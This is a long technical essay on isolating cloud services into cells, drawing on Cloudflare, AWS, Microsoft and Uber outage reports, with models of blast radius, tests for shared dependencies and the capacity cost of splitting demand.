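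The engineers had been changing the database gradually, one part at a time, but this couldn't limit the harm because the database's output still went to the whole network at once. The gradual change also made the outage harder to understand. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing. The engineers first suspected an attack, and by coincidence Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down too. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

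The same file also caused a fault on Cloudflare's older proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic. Customers on that proxy saw no errors, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots may have turned away many real people. A check that counted only server errors would have missed this fault.

The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Engineers were gradually raising the amount of each request that Cloudflare's firewall could inspect when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they switched it off through the global configuration system, which had no gradual mode. The change triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for many years, and sites accounting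 for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began returning errors, according to Cloudflare (2025). The change took a minute to reach the whole network, automated alerts followed two minutes later, and service was back after about 25 minutes.

Both faults appeared almost immediately, so even short waves would have caught them. If the December change had gone first to a typical 2% of the network, it would have broken about 0.6% of traffic instead of 28%.

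Cloudflare could have avoided this gap. Liguori wrote in June 2020 that AWS releases configuration in stages, as it does software, and automatically reverses a change if, for example, a service can't read its configuration file. Cloudflare's failure in November was close to that example.

### The repairs, and the outage they caused

Cloudflare made the repairs its first priority, under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small", and finished them in spring 2026. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. It covers data files like the one in November and switches like the one in December. If a program can't read a new file, it should now keep using the old one. Cloudflare expects the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the fault.

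Cloudflare also began running independent copies of some services for different groups of customers, which it calls "process segmentation". The name suggests that the copies may still share machines or data, which would make them less independent than full cells. Workers, which runs customers' own programs, now has several copies, including one only for free customers that gets updates first. In one seven-day period, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers, or about one every three and a half hours. Any release that takes longer than that overlaps with the next, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a fault. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* warns against starting a release before there has been time to see whether the last one caused problems.

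Configuration mistakes continued during the work. On 22 January 2026, an automated error leaked internet routes from a router at one data centre, in Miami, according to Cloudflare. On 20 February, the repair work itself caused a more serious incident.

Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet. Engineers used to remove these blocks by hand when customers asked. As part of Code Orange, they replaced this risky manual work with a program that regularly looked for blocks awaiting deletion and removed them. The program's query named the right filter but gave it no value, so the server ignored the filter and returned every block. The program then started deleting them.

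The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%, in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the other customers were unaffected because the program worked through the list gradually. At that rate, deleting everything would have taken more than three hours. A release in waves would have paused to check that the affected customers were still online, but the program had no such check. A limit of 50 deletions per run would have stopped it in less than three minutes. Cloudflare has since planned an automatic cut-off for changes that go too fast or too far.

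Stopping the program didn't bring the blocks back. Many customers could restore theirs from Cloudflare's dashboard, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings, which engineers had to send out again to every machine in the network. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, although their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, comes to an hour less.

Hochstein (2026) observes in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that Cloudflare was already building a faster way to recover from such failures but hadn't finished it, and that a known risk always remains until the fix is ready. Deleting things is also dangerous in itself, as AWS found when Physalia's control plane deleted cells that only looked empty. An operator moving to staged releases should probably release the new tools in stages too, starting with a version that only lists what it would delete.

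It is too early to say how well the repairs work. As of late October 2026, Cloudflare had published no report of another global outage, but half a year without one is weak evidence, since Cloudflare called its November 2025 outage its worst since 2019. Smaller failures are still common. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* counted between 78 and 95 incidents of all sizes a month from April to August 2026. An incident on 26 November affected the dashboard and APIs, but not the delivery of stored files or the security features, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026).

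### Which customers go first

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) recommends phased releases in guidance it wrote with two US agencies. Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* lists the phases, which start with the software maker's own teams. Employees are a good first group because they can report problems quickly and have more or less agreed to put up with them. However, there are usually too few of them to find rare bugs, and they may not use the product as customers do.

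Cloudflare next releases changes to its free customers. This protects revenue and is arguably fair, since those customers pay nothing, but they may not use the features that break. The December bug affected only sites that were on the older proxy and used the Cloudflare Managed Ruleset, a set of firewall rules. Free customers seem to get a separate set by default, judging by the instructions Cloudflare published that week, so a first wave of only free customers might have looked healthy.

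An operator whose customers all pay has to decide whether the same customers should always get each release first. Suppose it has about 50 cells and releases 50 times a week, and one release in 100 breaks the first cell. If the first cell never changes, its customers have an outage about every two weeks. If the cells take turns, each has one about every two years. Taking turns is fairer, but engineers know a permanent first cell better and can more easily tell when it behaves oddly.

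A reasonable compromise is to keep a permanent first cell for employees and customers who volunteer, perhaps in return for early access to new features or a lower price. The second wave can then rotate among the other cells, as long as it always includes every major kind of customer. For the invoicing service, that would mean at least one large retailer and some businesses from each country it serves.

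### When a security fix can't wait

Releasing in waves delays fixes as well as faults. Brooker notes that attackers may learn of a security flaw at the same time as the operator. With the 50 cells and one-hour waits, the average wait for a fix is 2.6 hours, and most customers wait three hours.

The React flaw was urgent. It let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, and the React team gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to TechInformed (2025). But Cloudflare had already installed firewall rules against it on 2 December, three days before the outage. The change to the inspection limit was meant to extend that protection, and Cloudflare was releasing it gradually. The change that caused the outage, switching off an unused testing tool, wasn't urgent. During an emergency, an operator should decide separately for each change whether it needs to skip the waves.

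Even an urgent change rarely has to skip the waits completely. With waits of ten minutes instead of an hour, the last wave starts after half an hour, and the average customer gets the change after 26 minutes. Short waits miss slow faults, but they would have caught both of Cloudflare's global outages. They also let engineers use the normal release system, with its checks and automatic rollback. AWS lists skipping steps through manual emergency procedures as a common mistake, and people working by hand under pressure are especially likely to make errors.

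Some data has to change too often for a long bake time. Cloudflare updates its bot file every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods, so a one-hour bake time would leave a dozen versions waiting at once. For files like this, it is better to have each machine check a new file before using it and keep the old one if the check fails, and to release each version in waves a minute or two apart.

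Operators have the strongest reason to skip the waves when attackers are already breaking in, no temporary block is available and the damage can't be undone, as with stolen records. A half-hour outage may then be the smaller harm. Even so, the operator can install the fix in one cell, watch it for five minutes (Cloudflare's alerts in December took only three) and then update the other 49 together. This delays the fix by less than five minutes for the average customer.

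## Failures that reach every cell

Releasing changes in waves protects cells from one kind of shared fault, but they can still fail together if they share a router, a dependency or an automatic process, or if something triggers the same hidden bug in all of them at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent units. Four outages between 2020 and 2026 show how this happens. In one of them, the boundary between cells held, but several other services depended on the cell that failed.

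### Kinesis, 2020: a router without cells

Kinesis is an AWS service that collects streams of data, such as log entries or website clicks, so that programs can process them as they arrive. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), the back end, which processes the streams, was already divided into many cells. A front-end fleet of many thousands of servers checked each caller's identity, enforced limits and sent each request to the right cell. This fleet was Kinesis's cell router, and AWS had not finished dividing it into cells.

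Each front-end server kept a map in memory showing which cell handled which part of each stream. To keep the map current, it exchanged messages with every other front-end server, using at least one thread for each of them. A thread is a task that an operating system runs alongside others, and the system limits how many a server may have. Adding 100 servers to the fleet would add at least 100 threads to every existing server.

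On 25 November 2020, AWS added a fairly small number of servers between 2:44 and 3:47 a.m. Pacific time. The existing servers took up to an hour to detect the new ones. As they did, every server in the fleet exceeded the thread limit. The servers could no longer complete their maps, so they couldn't route requests to the back-end cells, which were presumably still healthy. The first alarms went off at 5:15.

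Engineers suspected the new servers early and began removing them, but they saw so many kinds of error that they didn't confirm the cause until 9:39 a.m. They then had to restart the whole fleet. Building the map uses the same resources as answering requests, so a server that came back too quickly could look unhealthy and drop out again. The engineers started at 10:07 a.m. and could add only a few hundred servers an hour. Kinesis returned to normal at 10:23 p.m., 17 hours after the first alarms.

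Dividing a front end of 5,000 servers into ten cells would cut the threads needed for messages by 90%, and adding servers to one cell would affect only that cell. AWS was already doing this work and promised to speed it up. Because the number of threads grew with the whole fleet, every cell depended on the thread limit, which a diagram of Kinesis would not have shown as a component.

Other services failed too, including Cognito, which logs people in to applications. Cognito used Kinesis to collect usage data that was helpful but not essential. Its servers stored the data locally while Kinesis was down, but a hidden bug made the servers hang as the backlog grew. AWS staff then couldn't update the public status page in the usual way, because the tool for doing so relied on Cognito.

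### Kinesis, 2024: one cell that many services needed

By 2024, Kinesis had several cells in each region for outside customers and several more that only AWS's own services used. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes how one of these internal cells failed on 30 July. AWS had been moving its cells to a new management system, which monitored the servers in a cell and divided the work among them. The system had run in many cells for many months, but the cell that failed had an unusual workload, with a very large number of shards (the parts of a stream) that each carried very little data.

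The failure developed in five steps:

1. At 9:09 a.m. Pacific time, a routine release began in one availability zone of the cell. The new software was harmless, but installing it meant taking servers out of service and putting them back.
2. The management system moved work from those servers to others. It balanced the amount of data but not the number of parts, so a few servers received a huge number of nearly idle parts.
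3. Every server regularly reported on each part it handled. The reports from these few servers became so large that they arrived late and delayed reports from other servers.
4. The management system treated the missing reports as a sign of failure and moved work away from healthy servers.
5. All this movement overloaded the component that sets up secure connections. From 2:45 p.m., requests to the cell became slow or failed.

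The first errors appeared more than five and a half hours after the release began. Engineers began cutting less urgent traffic at 4:25 p.m. and later added capacity for secure connections. By 7:21 the cell was handling the vast majority of requests, and the affected services were back to normal by 9:37.

The other Kinesis cells in the region kept working, so the fault stayed within one cell. But that cell carried data for other AWS services, including CloudWatch Logs and the system that notifies customers' programs about events in S3, so the failure also affected customers who had never used Kinesis directly. Some of them ran programs on the Elastic Container Service with a default setting that made a program wait until CloudWatch Logs accepted its log entry. Those programs stopped responding to health checks, while programs that could discard log entries ran normally. S3 did not finish delivering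 its delayed notifications until 2:38 a.m. on 1 August, more than a day after the cell had recovered.

The blast radius of such a failure depends on whose customers the operator counts. Suppose a region has 20 equal Kinesis cells and a logging service keeps all its data in one of them. If that cell fails, Kinesis loses 5% of its capacity, but the whole logging service goes down. If the logging service has ten cells of its own, each using a different Kinesis cell, the same failure affects 10% of its customers. Cells therefore need to match along the whole chain of services, which is hard when different teams run those services.

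### DynamoDB, 2025: an empty address

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through a DNS name that differs by region. The record for that name changes often as AWS adds load balancers and removes broken ones, so AWS automated the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that make them. The Planner draws up a plan, which lists the load balancers for each name, and the Enactor installs the plan in Route 53. Three independent copies of the Enactor ran in three availability zones, so that updates could continue if one zone failed. But the whole region shared one plan, because this made capacity easier to manage.

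On the night of 19 October 2025, two Enactors acted in an order that the designers had not allowed for, a type of bug called a race condition:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusual delays while installing it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly installed one of them.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main regional name with its old one.
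4. The second Enactor ran its clean-up, which deleted plans much older than the one it had just installed. One of these was the old plan now in use.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the name lost all its addresses, so programs couldn't open new connections to DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. DynamoDB's global tables, which keep copies of data in several regions, still worked elsewhere. The deletion also stopped every Enactor from installing another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

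Each of the three Enactors could stop without stopping the others, but they all wrote to the same record, so any one of them could damage it. A clean-up program deleted something still in use, as with Physalia's empty-looking cells and Cloudflare's address blocks. Either a second check immediately before the write or a rule against deleting the active plan would have prevented this sequence. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add safeguards against wrong plans.

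Engineers had restored the record by 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40. Other services took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out servers, has a control plane that holds a lease on every physical machine. It uses DynamoDB to check on each machine every few minutes, so the leases gradually ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, so many machines needed new leases that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the control plane's servers, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

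Next, a backlog of network settings left new servers without working connections. They failed the health checks run by AWS's load balancers, which then removed healthy capacity. Engineers turned off this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. According to AWS, the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m., nearly 12 hours after DynamoDB recovered. Rented servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, which is what static stability should achieve.

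The failure even reached other regions. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis database, couldn't use a common type of login to run queries in any region. A defect made Redshift check those logins through a service in Northern Virginia.

### Microsoft 365, 2026: load that spread a bug

The Exchange outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 began in the network gateways, the servers that connections to Exchange pass through. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect that made these servers unresponsive under heavier load. The report lists three triggers: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the gateways that Exchange used, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have caused an outage without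 the defect.

The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage arrived in a July update and caused no trouble for more than three months. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that parts of a Windows process had to wait for one another, until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft missed it because it had focused its load tests on weaker machines.

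Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's preliminary report, says nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of action. That alone would increase the load on the remaining servers by about 16%. The preliminary report attributed the loss to an unrelated fault the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

Once a server stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to healthy servers, which then hit the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft's barriers to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others didn't work, and Office Watch notes that the preliminary report didn't explain why. An obvious guess is that redistributing traffic spread the failure, since a system that can send requests to another region can also overload it.

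Waiting traffic also overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. The usual rollback tools couldn't quickly remove a change that was several months old, so engineers wrote an update to restore the earlier behaviour. They began installing it at 7:20 a.m. UTC on 13 November and brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

Microsoft dates the impact from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. That is six hours longer than the outage Infoblox measured in internet traffic. Both figures can be right because service returned at different times for different customers. Redmond (2026) reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that email to his organisation resumed after nearly 18 hours.

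Office Watch quotes Microsoft as saying that Exchange can't bypass these gateways "for scale reasons". The gateways were therefore a shared router, like the Kinesis front end in 2020.

### Five ways cells stop being independent

The causes of these outages fall into five groups, and most of the outages combine more than one.

| Cause | Where it appeared | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
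| Shared router | Kinesis in 2020, Microsoft's gateways | Dividing the router into cells, each with a tested maximum size |
| Shared dependency | The Kinesis cell that several AWS services used in 2024, DynamoDB for EC2 | Giving each cell its own copy, or making cells able to work without it |
| Shared automation | DynamoDB's DNS updates, Cloudflare's global configuration system | Changing one cell at a time, with a limit on deletions |
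| Latent bug in every copy | Microsoft's July update | Keeping the trigger from reaching all copies at once |
| Load that moves to healthy cells | Microsoft's gateways | Refusing traffic from other cells, or capping it |

A bug in every cell causes a common-cause failure only if something triggers it in more than one of them. Every Kinesis cell that used the new management system had the same weakness, but only one had the workload that triggered it. AWS had time to protect the others, and made the same corrections in every region with the new design. At Microsoft, load triggered the failure, and each server that failed increased the load on the rest.

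A date can also trigger a fault in every cell at once. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) lists expired security certificates among the causes of recurring outages. If 50 cells have certificates that expire on the same day, and the renewal program has stopped working without anyone noticing, all 50 will fail together. Setting different expiry dates takes almost no effort and limits the first failure to one cell, which also warns engineers about the rest.

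Systems meant to keep the service available did much of the damage in three of the four outages. Kinesis' management system moved work away from healthy servers, DynamoDB's clean-up deleted the active plan, and Microsoft's gateways passed on the traffic that overwhelmed them. Hochstein includes such systems among the permanent risks. They are hard to do without, but their actions should be capped or limited to one cell at a time.

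The limit matters most for traffic. Suppose a service has three equal regions, each running at 60% of capacity, and a hidden bug makes a region lock up at 80% of capacity. If one region fails and its traffic moves to the other two, each rises to 90% and locks up, and everyone loses service. If the other two refuse the traffic, a third of customers lose service. If each accepts traffic only until it reaches 75%, the two can take half of the failed region's customers, so only a sixth of all customers lose service.

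A cap like this is probably the best arrangement for failures caused by load or a power cut, but not for those caused by poison requests. It works only if engineers know the point at which the system locks up, and tests on weaker machines can give a figure that is too high.

### Why adding cells stops helping

A simple model shows how much these shared causes matter. Suppose a service has c equal cells. A share β of all faults strikes every cell, and each of the other faults strikes exactly one. The mean blast radius per fault is then:

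mean blast radius = (1 − β) / c + β

Adding cells shrinks only the first part. With β = 0.1 and 50 cells, the result is 0.9 / 50 + 0.1, or 11.8%. With 500 cells, it is 10.2%.

| Cells | No shared faults | 1% of faults strike every cell | 10% of faults strike every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 19.0% |
| 50 | 2% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

For an operator with 50 cells and a β of 10%, halving β would lower the mean to 6.9%, whereas having ten times as many cells would lower it only to 10.2%. Shared faults cause more than half of the expected harm once the number of cells exceeds (1 − β) / β, which is nine cells if β is 10% and 99 if β is 1%.

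The mean can hide how uneven the outcomes are. In 100 faults with β = 0.1 and 50 cells, 90 harm 2% of customers each and ten harm everyone. A typical customer experiences about 12 outages, ten of them global, even though most of the incidents the operator sees are small. Reliability engineers use a similar quantity, the beta factor, but normally count the failures of a single unit, which would make the figure here 85% rather than 10%.

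The model leaves out faults that hit several cells but not all of them, such as three cells or half. It also leaves out the length of outages. Global outages may last longer than local ones, as when Kinesis' engineers had to restart thousands of servers slowly, and this would make β matter even more. Finally, the model keeps the number of faults constant as the operator adds cells. That is reasonable for customers' poison requests, but 500 cells may contain more machines than 50, and therefore have more breakdowns.

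An operator will rarely know β accurately. If β is 5%, there is a 21% chance that none of the next 30 faults will reach every cell. A few years without a global outage are therefore weak evidence that β is low, and the operator has to search for shared causes.

### Finding what the cells share

The first step in testing isolation is to list every shared component. For the invoicing service with 50 cells, an engineer can follow one request from a customer's browser to the database and back, writing down everything that more than one cell uses. The list will probably include the web address, the security certificate, the router, the login service, logging, encryption keys and the limits on the company's cloud account. A second list should cover what engineers need during an outage, such as the release tools, the alarms and the status page.

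For each item, the engineer should ask what the cells do if it stops, becomes slow or returns wrong responses. The last case is easy to forget. During the DynamoDB outage, AWS's support site moved to another region as planned. The site was also designed to skip the account-information system if that system didn't respond, but the system returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

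The list should also include numbers that grow with the whole service, like the thread count in Kinesis' front end. One way to find them is to ask what would change inside an existing cell if the operator added ten more cells. Nothing should change, so if each server would open more connections or load a larger file, the cells share a limit that someone needs to measure and monitor.

People will leave things out, so the operator should check the list against at least a month of recorded network traffic, to include month-end work. If several cells contact a destination that isn't on the list, that destination is an undiscovered shared component. Any direct connection from one cell to another counts as one too. Either finding means the documented design is wrong, even if it hasn't caused an outage.

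### Switching off a cell

The next test is to disable one cell. The operator should try this first in a copy of the service, then in the permanent first cell for employees and volunteers. Beforehand, the operator places a test account in every cell, has a program outside the service log in to each account and issue an invoice once a minute, and decides what result will end the test early.

The cells are not isolated if any account outside the disabled cell fails or becomes noticeably slower. They also fail the test if traffic to the other 49 cells rises, because then something is moving load that should stay in the disabled cell. If some calls to outside systems stop completely, another service may have relied on that one cell. A test like this on the internal Kinesis cell should have revealed how much of AWS depended on it.

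The test should last longer than any buffer, cache or lease. In the 2020 outage, Lambda's errors began to rise an hour after Kinesis failed, when locally stored measurements had used up too much memory. Cognito's errors didn't rise significantly until nearly two hours after the first alarms. A half-hour test would have missed both increases. The operator should run the test twice, once with the cell switched off and once with it accepting connections but never answering, because callers may handle the first case well but hang in the second.

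Disabling a single server doesn't test what happens when the whole unit fails. *Three Data Centers, One Failure Domain* (Tokar, 2026) describes what happened when one of Cloudflare's three core data centres near Portland had power problems on 2 November 2023. Cloudflare had spent years designing its control plane to survive the loss of any one of the three, and much of it did. The trouble came from highly available services that depended on systems that went down with the site.

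The test should also cover bringing the cell back, because both Microsoft's gateways and EC2's control plane collapsed again under their backlogs. The operator should save or simulate several hours of waiting requests and release them as the cell restarts. If other cells slow down during the recovery, they share something with it. If the cell can't recover until an engineer limits its traffic by hand, the cells may still be properly isolated, but a failure of several cells would last much longer than necessary. AWS is now building tests of this kind for EC2's lease system.

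### Sending a poison request

To test confinement, the operator needs a request that reliably crashes a worker. Engineers can build a special version of the software that crashes when it receives a request from one test account. They install this version in a copy of the service with at least two cells, because attackers could exploit a permanent way to crash the live service. The test program should retry at least as persistently as a real customer's program.

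With ordinary cells, only workers in the test account's cell should crash, and with shuffle sharding inside a cell, only those in the account's own shard should. If each customer has five workers and a sixth one crashes, requests are reaching workers outside the shard. The program should keep sending requests for much longer than the system takes to replace a failed worker, in case the replacements crash too.

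The operator should repeat the test through every route into the service, including the website, customers' own programs, uploaded files and scheduled jobs. Often one of these routes is older than the cells and bypasses the router. If the router itself crashes, it is interpreting more of the request than it should.

A crash test won't reveal whether corrupted data can spread between cells. To check, an engineer can put an invoice with a unique, meaningless name in one cell and search the other cells for that name a day later. If it turns up, a program is copying data between cells and could copy a damaged record too.

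### Cutting off the control plane

Finally, the operator blocks all connections between the control plane and the rest of the service for several hours. Existing customers should notice nothing. If any of them lose service, the cells depend on the control plane for everyday work, and a fault in it can stop every cell.

While the control plane is still unreachable, the operator should restart one router and one worker. A router that holds its map only in memory may work normally until a restart erases the map. Replacing a broken worker may also require the control plane. During the DynamoDB outage, credentials expired on some of Redshift's machines, and its automation tried to replace those machines with new EC2 servers, which it couldn't launch. The last of the affected customers' databases became available more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered.

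A control plane can do more harm by sending bad instructions than by sending none. To test for this, the operator should publish an empty map of customers to cells in the copy of the service, then a map with half the customers missing. Routers should reject both, keep the old map and raise an alarm. If they accept either, a single automated mistake can cut off customers in every cell, even if the cells did well in the other tests.

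These tests need repeating because one new dependency can make an earlier passing result invalid. For example, a developer who adds a call to a shared address-checking service can make 50 independent cells depend on that service in an afternoon. The operator can run the traffic check continuously, and the disruptive tests a few times a year and after any change to the router or the control plane. Load tests should use every type of machine in service, including the newest, and increase the load until a cell fails.

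## What isolation costs and when it is not worth paying

Whether isolation is cheap depends mainly on how small the parts are and how much spare capacity the service had before. AWS's guide to cells suggests that an application with 30 servers might keep the same 30 after the operator divides it, with only a cell router added. MacCárthaigh's article for AWS concludes that shuffle sharding "usually comes at no additional cost". But the guide's list of drawbacks includes a high cost of infrastructure, a more complex architecture, special tools for running many copies, and the router itself.

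### Thirty servers in one pool or in ten cells

Suppose the 30 servers have 24 servers' worth of work at peak, so each runs at 80% of capacity. If one breaks, the other 29 run at 83%, and no customer notices.

If the operator divides the 30 servers into ten cells of three, each cell has 2.4 servers' worth of work. When one server breaks, the other two would have to run at 120% of capacity, so the whole cell may fail. To survive this, each cell needs a fourth server, which raises the total to 40. Three cells of ten would need no extra servers, because each cell has eight servers' worth of work, and the nine left after a failure could handle it at 89% of capacity.

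An operator who wants three cells can keep the same 30 servers. With ten cells, 30 servers are enough only if they were at most two-thirds busy before the split. Many companies' servers are less busy than that, so AWS's suggestion is often realistic, but those companies have already paid for the spare capacity.

The example also counts only servers. If the service's database has a standby copy, the operator's two database machines become twenty smaller ones. AWS notes that discounts for long-term rental reduce the extra cost, but they don't reduce the number of machines.

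### When one of eight servers breaks

The same calculation shows why shuffle sharding needs less spare capacity than fixed shards. Suppose eight equally busy servers each use a share u of their capacity, and the service must survive the loss of any one of them.

- In one pool, the servers do 8u of work. After a failure, seven servers share it, so each carries 8u/7. This can't exceed 1, so u can be at most 7/8, or 87.5%.
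- In fixed pairs, the failed server's partner has to do the work of both, or 2u. So u can be at most 50%.
- With shuffle sharding, each server belongs to seven of the 28 possible pairs, one with each other server. If all the pairs are equally busy, each accounts for u/7 of a server's load. When the server fails, each of the other seven takes over u/7 and carries 8u/7 in total. The limit is 87.5% again.

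A service with enough work for seven servers needs eight servers in one pool or with shuffle sharding, but fourteen in fixed pairs, so shuffle sharding costs less than fixed pairs.

A failed server's load spreads across all the others only if customers use the pairs evenly. MacCárthaigh's illustration has eight customers on eight servers. If each server has two equally busy customers whose second servers differ, its load goes to only two servers when it fails. Each of them then carries 1.5 times its normal load, and the limit on normal utilization falls to 67%. A service with thousands of similar customers comes close to the 87.5% limit, but one with a few large customers may not.

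A poison request takes down two of the eight servers and adds 29% to the load on each of the other six, so each server can run at no more than 78% of capacity before the failure. Surviving this at peak load takes about an eighth more servers than a single pool would need to survive one broken machine. In a pool of 100 workers with five per customer, the limit is about 95%, compared with 99% for surviving one broken machine in an ordinary pool, so MacCárthaigh's claim is nearly right for large pools but too optimistic for small ones.

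### The cost of dividing demand

Dividing a service into cells has a drawback even if no machine ever breaks. In a large pool, some customers are busy while others are idle, so total demand stays fairly steady. A small cell has fewer customers, so its demand varies more relative to its size.

Suppose a service needs 10,000 units of capacity on average, and requests arrive independently. Independent arrivals are usually modeled as a Poisson process, in which the standard deviation of demand (its typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. A reserve of three standard deviations is enough about 99.9% of the time.

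For one pool, the standard deviation is √10,000 = 100 units, so the reserve is 300 units, or 3% of average demand. If the operator divides the service into 100 cells, each has an average demand of 100 units and a standard deviation of √100 = 10. Each cell needs a reserve of 30 units, or 30%. In general, with c cells and a total average demand of M, the reserve as a share of demand is:

reserve = 3 × √(c / M)

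| Cells | Average demand per cell | Reserve per cell | Total capacity | Compared with one pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 10,300 | |
| 10 | 1,000 | 95 (9.5%) | 10,950 | 6% more |
| 50 | 200 | 42 (21%) | 12,120 | 18% more |
| 100 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 13,000 | 26% more |

The reserve grows only with the square root of the number of cells, while the blast radius is inversely proportional to the number of cells. Going from one cell to ten reduces the blast radius from 100% to 10% and requires 6% more capacity. Going from ten to 100 reduces it by only nine more percentage points and requires a further 19%.

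The 100 cells are also slightly less safe than the single pool. Each cell has a reserve of three standard deviations, but at any moment there is about a one in eight chance that at least one cell is over its limit. Making that as unlikely as an overload of the single pool would take about 4.2 standard deviations per cell, or 42% spare capacity. Few operators would pay for this, because an overloaded cell affects only 1% of customers.

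*Surprising Scalability of Multitenancy* (Brooker, 2023) describes the same effect from the cloud provider's side. The cost of a system roughly follows its peak traffic, while its value to customers follows the average, so a provider gains by mixing many unrelated workloads on the same machines. Brooker puts the gain at about the square root of the number of workloads. Strictly, only the reserve above average load shrinks this way, since the peak can't fall below the average.

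Brooker also warns that real demand is much more uneven than the Poisson model assumes, because one use of a service tends to lead to another. This increases the spare capacity that cells need. If requests arrive in bursts of nine, the standard deviation triples. A single pool then needs 9% spare capacity and 100 cells need 90% each, so the cells need 74% more total capacity than the pool.

### When everyone is busy at the same time

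Splitting requires much less extra capacity if customers are busy at the same times, because then even a single pool gains little from averaging their loads. The invoicing service is probably like this, since most businesses send invoices at the end of the month.

Splitting takes less extra capacity when demand also varies for reasons that affect all customers equally. Suppose this shared variation has a standard deviation of 10% of average demand, which is 1,000 units for the whole service, compared with 100 units of independent variation. A single pool now needs about 30% spare capacity. Each of 100 cells has ten units of shared variation and ten of independent variation, which combine to √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 units, so each cell needs 42% spare. Splitting therefore takes 9% more capacity in total, instead of 26% without the shared variation. If the shared variation is 20%, splitting takes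 only 4% more.

Gavra (2026), in *The Mathematics of Multi-Tenancy*, reports that large pools can save less in practice than the theory predicts. Gavra believes that Amazon's S3 evens out its load well by placing unrelated workloads on the same disks, but never saw nearly as good a result at LinkedIn or at Confluent, a data-streaming company. When a pool saves less than predicted, dividing it into cells also costs the operator less.

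However, a few large customers can make cells much more expensive. *heat sandbox*, an interactive model of pooled demand, includes a rule of thumb that one large customer raises peak demand to about 1 + s × (b − 1) times the average, where s is the customer's share of the load and b is the ratio of its own peak to its own average. Suppose ten customers each account for 5% of the load, and each occasionally triples its traffic, never at the same time as another. A single pool needs 10% spare capacity to absorb these peaks. If the load is split into ten equal cells with one of these customers in each, that customer makes up half of its cell's load, so every cell needs 100% spare capacity.

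Isolation also limits how far a single customer can burst. In an ordinary pool of 100 workers, a customer can briefly use any that are idle, but with a shuffle shard of five it can use only those five. Brooker explains that S3 spreads each customer's data over a very large number of disks, which lets customers reach peaks that would otherwise be too expensive to provide. If customers choose a service mainly because it absorbs sudden peaks, confining them to small shards makes it less attractive.

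How the operator assigns customers to cells also affects how much capacity it needs. Suppose half the customers are in Europe and half in Australia, and each half needs eight units of capacity by day and two at night. Cells that mix the two halves need ten units in total at any hour. Separate European and Australian cells need eight each, sixteen in total, unless the operator can rent servers by the hour and release them overnight. Laws about where data may be stored can still justify the separation.

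### Uber: putting the reserve to work

Uber's two regions show how expensive a reserve can become. Each city's traffic went to one region, but, as in the fixed-pair case, each region had enough servers to carry all of Uber's traffic if the other failed. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of about four million processor cores stood idle even at the busiest time, and that average utilisation was about 20%.

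According to its records, the company needed the full reserve for less than 20 hours a year, when more than half the cities had to change region while traffic was near its weekly peak. It couldn't rent the capacity for only those hours, because no large cloud provider can guarantee several hundred thousand cores within minutes.

Uber instead ranked its services by importance and let the less important ones run on the reserve of the critical ones. During a failover at peak time, an automatic system proceeds roughly like this:

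1. It stops test programs and less important services, which makes room for the critical services to take on the other region's traffic.
2. It clears data-analysis jobs from another group of machines.
3. It starts services of middling importance on those machines before stopping their old copies, so they stay available throughout.
4. It restarts the less important services there, or on rented cloud servers, within an hour. Test programs stay off until the failover ends.

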